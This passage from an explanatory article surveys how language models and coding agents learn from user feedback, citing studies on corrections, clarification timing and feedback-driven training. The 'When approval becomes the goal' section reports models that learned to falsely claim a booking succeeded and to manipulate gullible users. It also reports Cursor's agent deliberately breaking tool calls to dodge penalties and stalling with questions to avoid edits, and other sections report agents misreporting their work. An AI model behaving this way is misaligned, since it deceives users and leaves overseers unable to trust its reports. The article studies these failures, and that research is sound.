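| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B before | After | Qwen3-8B before | After, WildFeedback | After, random conversations |
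|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and code) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Most of the gains were modest, and two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, improved by less than 2 points on every benchmark. The answers in the logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the useful information was in the users' replies.

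The effects were much larger when the model learned from one user. Qwen3-4B summarized posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. After 50 replies, its summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 replies more than 95%. Learning from the replies worked at least as well as giving the original model a description of the user's tastes. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 replies, the model soon adapted. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

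These simulated users were unusually helpful, though, because they were instructed to comment after every answer, in straightforward language, and only on the preferences in their profile. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish a helpful user from one who is trying to make the model unsafe.

### Different updates for different complaints

Suppose the laptop's owner asks for an email to a colleague and replies, "The meeting is on Tuesday, and make it more formal." The first correction fixes a factual error, but the formal tone may suit only this colleague. Self-distillation treats both as reasons to change the model's usual behavior. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real feedback in a similar way, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe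 to be made vegan hasn't shown that the model should make every pasta recipe that way.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into separate points. Their system, SLIFT, sorts these points by asking whether a fully valid answer to the original request could have left them out:

- If it couldn't, the point is a "Fix", such as a factual correction.
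- If it could, the point is a "Spec", such as a request for an analogy from the kitchen.
- If the point gives no reliable direction for the original task, as with a request for an unrelated poem, it is a "Null".

SLIFT trains two small add-ons to the same language model. The first learns from Fix points through self-distillation, which changes the model's default answers. The second learns from Spec points. Given the request and the default answer, it either leaves the answer unchanged or outputs what to add. SLIFT ignores Null points.

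In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the points as Fix, 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null. A method that learns from whole messages in the same way would therefore learn from many points that shouldn't affect default behavior.

The researchers first trained on simulated feedback and tested on new tasks from MemoryBench, a benchmark for learning from past interactions:

| What the model learned from | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
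|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Whole messages, by self-distillation | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Fix points only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Fix and Spec points | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Sorting helped both models, and keeping the Spec points separate helped more than discarding them. With real feedback, Ministral3-14B gained 3.8 points on following instructions and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but only about 1 point on new requests from the same source as the training data. Without examples in which the second add-on left the answer unchanged, the instruction-following score fell from 69.7 to 57.6.

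Li and colleagues also compared the quality of simulated and real feedback. A language model judged whether each piece was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it identified a problem. Simulated feedback met all four criteria for 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real feedback. The gap was almost as large when they compared similar kinds of tasks. Results with simulated users, including the fast personalization above, therefore probably overstate how quickly a model would learn from real people.

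SLIFT also doesn't distinguish between users. The second add-on can learn that requests for explanations often call for an analogy, but it can't learn that one particular person hates analogies unless it trains on that person's messages alone.

### Why people say so little

Chatbot users often give vague feedback, even though people give each other detailed feedback at work and in school. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 users to find out why. One said, "I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it". Others lacked the right adjectives, or found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong. Several inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback.

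The researchers identified four barriers, and the model's behavior contributes to each:

- **Common ground:** the model loses track of the goal, and the user starts over instead of correcting it.
- **Verifiability:** the model makes things up, and users under time pressure accept answers without checking them.
- **Communication:** the model doesn't ask what an unclear request means, and the user can't put the problem into words.
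- **Informativeness:** the model does too much or too little, and the user just writes "try again".

Users often have good reason to give little feedback. One participant accepted flawed answers and fixed them by hand because this was faster than more prompting. People correcting the robot arms in earlier sections faced the same trade-off, represented by a penalty in their reward for each push. A learner that treats silence as approval will therefore assume users are satisfied when they may have decided that complaining wasn't worth the effort.

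Even vague complaints can help a model correct its mistakes. In a smaller test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% of planted errors without feedback and 59.5% when told only that something was wrong. It fixed 65.9% when the feedback identified the problem and 80.8% when the feedback also gave the solution.

Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that makes feedback easier to give without changing the underlying model. Users can highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, compare two versions, or ask for an explanation of an answer. If they can't express what is wrong, they can open a side conversation in which the model asks them short questions. Twenty people completed one writing task with this interface and another with ChatGPT:

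| Property of the feedback | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
| Said specifically what to change | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Was clearly expressed | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

All the differences except the one in clarity were statistically significant. Pointing at a sentence seems to have helped people show where the problem was, but they still wrote things like "Need one more version". They felt they could express themselves better, but they didn't rate the final texts or their own productivity significantly higher. Nine of the 20 said the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. One remarked that the model never left comments for people, although they could leave comments for it.

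## Do these methods scale to language agents on long tasks?

A chatbot user reads each answer before writing the next message, so a complaint usually concerns the latest answer. An agent, a language model that acts through software such as a code editor or a booking system, may take hundreds of actions before anyone reacts. Suppose the laptop's owner asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference. After 40 actions, the agent presents an itinerary, and the owner replies, "No, not like this." The mistake may be the airport the agent chose at step 3 or its decision at step 38 to pay without checking. If the agent made one mistake, and it is equally likely to have happened at any step, the chance that it happened at a given step is 2.5%.

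An owner usually pushes a robot arm while the bad motion is happening, and the robot has a short list of features that the push could be about. The agent planning a trip has neither advantage, because the owner sees the itinerary but not the train that the agent rejected at step 12, and nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. An owner who says nothing may be satisfied, or may have fixed a problem without telling the agent, for example by rebooking the hotel.

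Language models make up for some of this. The agent can ask the owner questions. It also doesn't have to learn from this owner that the hotel should be near the conference, because its training text covers what travelers commonly want.

### Finding the step that went wrong

The simplest way to learn from the owner's reply is to make all 40 actions less likely. This penalizes 39 good actions along with the bad one. The good actions will also appear in trips the owner likes, so the errors can average out, but only over many trips.

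Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, describes the same problem in training its Composer 2.5 model. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error message and carries on, and one such error among hundreds of tool calls barely changes the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools, calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model toward the new probabilities for that turn only. This resembles the self-distillation that Kleine Buening and colleagues applied to chat replies, with a written hint in place of the user's complaint. But the method requires knowing which turn was wrong, and some mistakes, such as choosing the wrong airport, produce no error message.

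Cursor also trains its agent on feedback from live users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a system that turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version of the agent every five hours. Most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. They expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Although such a judgment shows more clearly whether the agent succeeded, it gives less information about which step to change.

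### What developers correct

The best records of how people react to agents come from coding, because some developers publish their sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 user messages. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in 50.2% of their messages. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Half of its turns lasted less than about 20 seconds, so most of these corrections came soon after the mistake.

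A learner that uses follow-up messages as feedback needs to distinguish objections from new requests. Otherwise, it would treat "now add a login page" as a complaint about the previous page. Under the labeling instructions in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a message counts as an objection if the person wants a mistake fixed, stops the agent before it finishes, or changes the approach because of what the agent did. A message doesn't count if it only gives the next step after finished work or adds information the agent could not have had.

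Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined what the objections were about. They used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions where a developer objected to something the agent did. An episode could fall into more than one category:

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
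| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% |

In 44.1% of the cases of misread intent, the developer had left an important gap in the request. For example, a developer who asked for "pagination" wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that scrolls forever, which was also a reasonable reading.

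Even a full transcript often doesn't show why something went wrong. The cause was impossible to determine in 26.9% of episodes, and two researchers who labeled the same 100 episodes agreed on the cause in only 65%. The logs showed a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes, and in 91.5% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected.

These counts omit developers who silently repair or discard the agent's code, so the table overrepresents mistakes that people complain about. Baumann and colleagues recovered part of this missing evidence by comparing the agent's code with what developers finally saved to their projects. Only 59.4% of the agent's code survived. The figure was 65.0% when the agent wrote nearly all the saved code, which may mean either that the code was better or that developers checked it less carefully.

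An agent can also fail to notice a correction. A robot's joint sensors register a push, but a language agent has to discover that someone has changed a file. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), simulated users made edits that conflicted with the agent's task. Silent edits lowered the success rate of every model tested, by 1.0 to 9.5 percentage points. Announcing the edits didn't dependably solve the problem, because most models didn't reliably use the message to find and reconcile the conflicting code.

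### Asking before it is too late

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose manager asks for a quarterly report without saying whether to use fiscal or calendar quarters. The agent spends 30 actions building the wrong table. Guessing wastes 15 actions on average if the agent considers both readings equally likely, but 3 if it is 90% sure of one. If interrupting the manager is as bad as wasting 5 actions, the agent should ask in the first case and guess in the second.

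Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes information from complete requests and checks, among other things, whether agents act on unconfirmed assumptions. They then supplied the missing information at set points, whether or not the agent had asked. The table gives the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded on short tasks with software tools:

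| When the agent got the information | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the task | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that learns the goal late has already worked toward the wrong one. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark came at the first or second action. In code repair, supplying a missing rule 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68. Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none therefore doesn't hold for every kind of information they tested.

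Three models could also decide for themselves when to ask questions in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may time their questions better, but the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, which run into September 2026, show that unprompted questions remain rare in practice.

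The simulated user always had the missing information ready. A manager can easily answer "fiscal or calendar?", but an owner who can't describe the kind of hotel they like may have no answer until they've seen a few.

Rewarding agents for asking can also go wrong. Cursor's agent learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Jackson and colleagues changed the reward.

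### A model that learns from its users every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested whether language models small enough to run on a phone can keep improving from their own daily work. Each day, a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks. A judge picked the good attempts, and at night the model trained on them through a small add-on. Kongsilp completed 127 runs, lasting up to a year.

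Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online store where the model searches for a product and either buys something or runs out of steps. A simulated user then reacts. In the early experiments, this user stayed silent 20% of the time and otherwise gave a fixed response to each kind of outcome. In later experiments, the users had different personalities, and Google's Gemini worded their reactions. These users might complain, thank the model for a failed attempt, or move on without comment.

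Kongsilp compared several judges. One knew the true outcome, and another was the model itself, with or without the user's words. The proposed alternative was a separate model that read the user's reaction and never changed during a run. This reader saw the request and what the user did and said next, but not the agent's work. It gave one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Typical reaction | What happened next |
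|---|---|---|
| 100, exactly right | "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | The model learned from the attempt |
| 80, acceptable | "Ok, that works" | It learned from the attempt at half weight |
| 20, one part wrong | "I said size 9" | It tried again, changing only that part |
| 0, wrong | "No, that's not what I asked" | It started again |
| Unclear | Silence, or "hmm" | It learned nothing |

The first version of the reader learned from satisfaction labels in existing chats, and it treated "I guess that'll do" as full praise. The second learned from a larger model's judgments of more varied reactions, but still tended to treat thanks for effort as approval. The third scored a reaction only after classifying it as a clear verdict on the result.

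The table shows average scores out of 100 on held-out shopping tasks after 14 days. Almost every row averages five runs:

| Judge | Simulated user | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None, so no learning | Simple | 14.2 |
| The model itself | Simple | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | Simple | 23.1 |
| Reader, first version | Simple | 39.7 |
| Reader, second version | Varied | 22.5 |
| Reader, third version | Varied | 45.1 |
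| True outcome | Simple | 63.2 |
| True outcome | Varied | 62–63 |

These averages combine runs with very different scores. With the second reader, two runs reached 55 and 57, while three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In one of those three, the reader gave a score of 100 when the model had bought nothing and the user left with "thank you so much for trying to help me!" On the same recorded reactions, the third reader mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second. Four of the third reader's five runs scored between 53 and 60, but the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

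A model that judged its own work improved for about a week and then declined. In the year-long runs, where it also saw the user's words, its score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5. The model that learned from true outcomes ended at 61.

Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives cleaner evidence, because all the runs started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs where a reader judged the reactions, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven runs ended with scores between 0 and 3.

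Keeping failures out of the lessons did not prevent a decline over a longer period. By day 60, the third reader's four surviving runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when the judge was given the true outcome. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and suggests testing whether having so few lessons explains the decline by limiting the judge given true outcomes to two lessons a day.

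Nearly all of the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase. When the feedback came from true outcomes, the share of test tasks that ended in a purchase rose from 19% to 99%, while the match between product and request hardly changed. The experiment therefore shows how easily bad feedback destroys a simple habit, but it provides little evidence about learning someone's tastes.

### When the user can't see the result

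WebShop's simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. In the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, an agent changes bookings, orders or phone plans, but the customer can't see the database that records what the agent did. Kongsilp ran the third reader on τ²-bench for 30 days, with Gemini 3 Flash as the customer. The agent practiced on airline and retail tasks, and the tests also included telecom tasks.

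The reader interpreted the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures, because thanks did not reliably indicate success. In conversations from before any training, the reader found clear approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures on retail tasks, but after 6% of successes and 30% of failures on airline tasks. Approval on airline tasks therefore multiplied the odds of failure by five. One likely reason is that some airline tasks require the agent to refuse the customer's request. A learner could correct for this if it knew these rates, but measuring them requires knowing the true outcomes.

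The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed before and after the 30 days, averaged over three runs:

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 |

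Misplaced thanks most clearly hurt the larger model's airline score. Telecom scores also fell when every lesson was correct, so that fall needs another explanation. About three quarters of those correct lessons came from airline tasks, which may have narrowed the models' skills. Kongsilp didn't run a version without learning on this benchmark, so the lessons may not have caused all of the decline.

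### When approval becomes the goal

In Kongsilp's runs, the agent learned from mistaken approval without seeking it. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to cause such approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and simulated users who approved or disapproved of its answers.

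In one test, a booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly to hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It sometimes discouraged the trip instead, for example by casting doubt on the weather. In another test, users talked about temptations such as drug use and rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users gave such feedback, the model learned to recognize them by background details hinting that they were gullible or dependent. It encouraged those users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

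On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the model often scored no worse than before training. Adding safety examples reduced the harmful behavior only slightly but improved the model's results on safety tests. Removing conversations that another model judged problematic worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be exploitable, so their results show that training can produce harmful behavior but don't measure how often this happens with real users.

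In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Small-scale tests with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. OpenAI then added sycophancy to its pre-release tests.

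Cursor's more recent system relies partly on what users do with the agent's work. In a comparison on live users, the trained agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The agent also found ways to get reward without doing the task better. For example, Cursor had been discarding attempts with broken tool calls, so the agent learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. But users can't object to failures they don't notice, so an agent that hid its failures better would also receive fewer dissatisfied messages.

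Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreported work made up a growing share of them. They suggest that current rewards may favor answers that sound complete, but did not test this.

### Discounting judgments that look biased

Some feedback is wrong because the person judged badly, even with everything in view. Paid raters who compare two answers may, for example, find it more probable that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives each comparison its own β, based on a language model's estimate D of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a bias:

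β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

θ is the value of D at which β falls to 0.5, and k sets how sharply β falls as D increases. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.72 gets β = 0.10, and one with D = 0.28 gets β = 0.90.

For the owner who steers badly, no single positive β could correct the robot's conclusion, but a separate β for each trip can. If the three trips over the laptop each have a β of 0.10 and the one around it has 0.90, the odds in favor of "around" are exp(0.90 − 0.30), or 1.8 to 1. But to assign those values, the judge has to suspect already that going over the laptop is the error.

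The researchers tested the method on questions covering 29 biases, with training data that preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Mistral-7B chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, less than 2% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with an adjusted β. The improvement depended on how well the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher with the adjusted β than with the fixed one. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, the difference was at most 1 point.

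The biased ratings were artificial, and the questions had known answers. The researchers used 20 labeled examples per bias to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong, and they also used known answers to choose k and θ. No such answers exist for an owner's taste in hotels. The researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model decides that someone's explicit choice isn't what they really prefer.

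### Do more capable models solve the problem?

Some evidence suggests that capable models can work out what people want from very little information. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned real coding sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user, and found that better-performing agents needed far fewer corrections. But its simulated user works best when goals are clearly defined, so those agents may have been better at programming rather than at inferring intent. In Tang and colleagues' data, breakdowns per user message fell over time, but the share of breakdowns that involved misread intent did not change significantly within either code editors or command-line tools.

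The opposing view is that better inference can't supply information that the request and its context don't contain. Suppose 80% of developers who ask for pagination want numbered pages, and nothing else distinguishes them from the other 20%. An agent that guesses as well as possible will build numbered pages every time and be wrong for the other 20%. Gulati and colleagues' models faced a similar limit on tasks with a missing goal, with a success rate of 0.40 without the information and 0.80 with it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete record of behavior can't be interpreted without assumptions. A more capable agent is better at using the available cues and recognizing when they are insufficient, but when they are, it still needs another cue or an answer from the user.

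In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI makes one such assumption explicit. The company says that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. It treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the guidance explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

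Putting instructions first limits how far an agent can replace a person's stated wishes with its own theory of what they want, but it doesn't ensure that the agent follows the instructions. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, the most common complaint was that agents broke explicit constraints. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

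The word "ordinarily" also leaves hard cases unresolved. Suppose the owner asks for the cheapest flight, which is in the evening, but has previously changed every cheap evening flight the agent booked to a more expensive morning one. The instruction conflicts with the owner's past choices, so the agent could ask whether price or departure time matters more this time, preferably before it pays.
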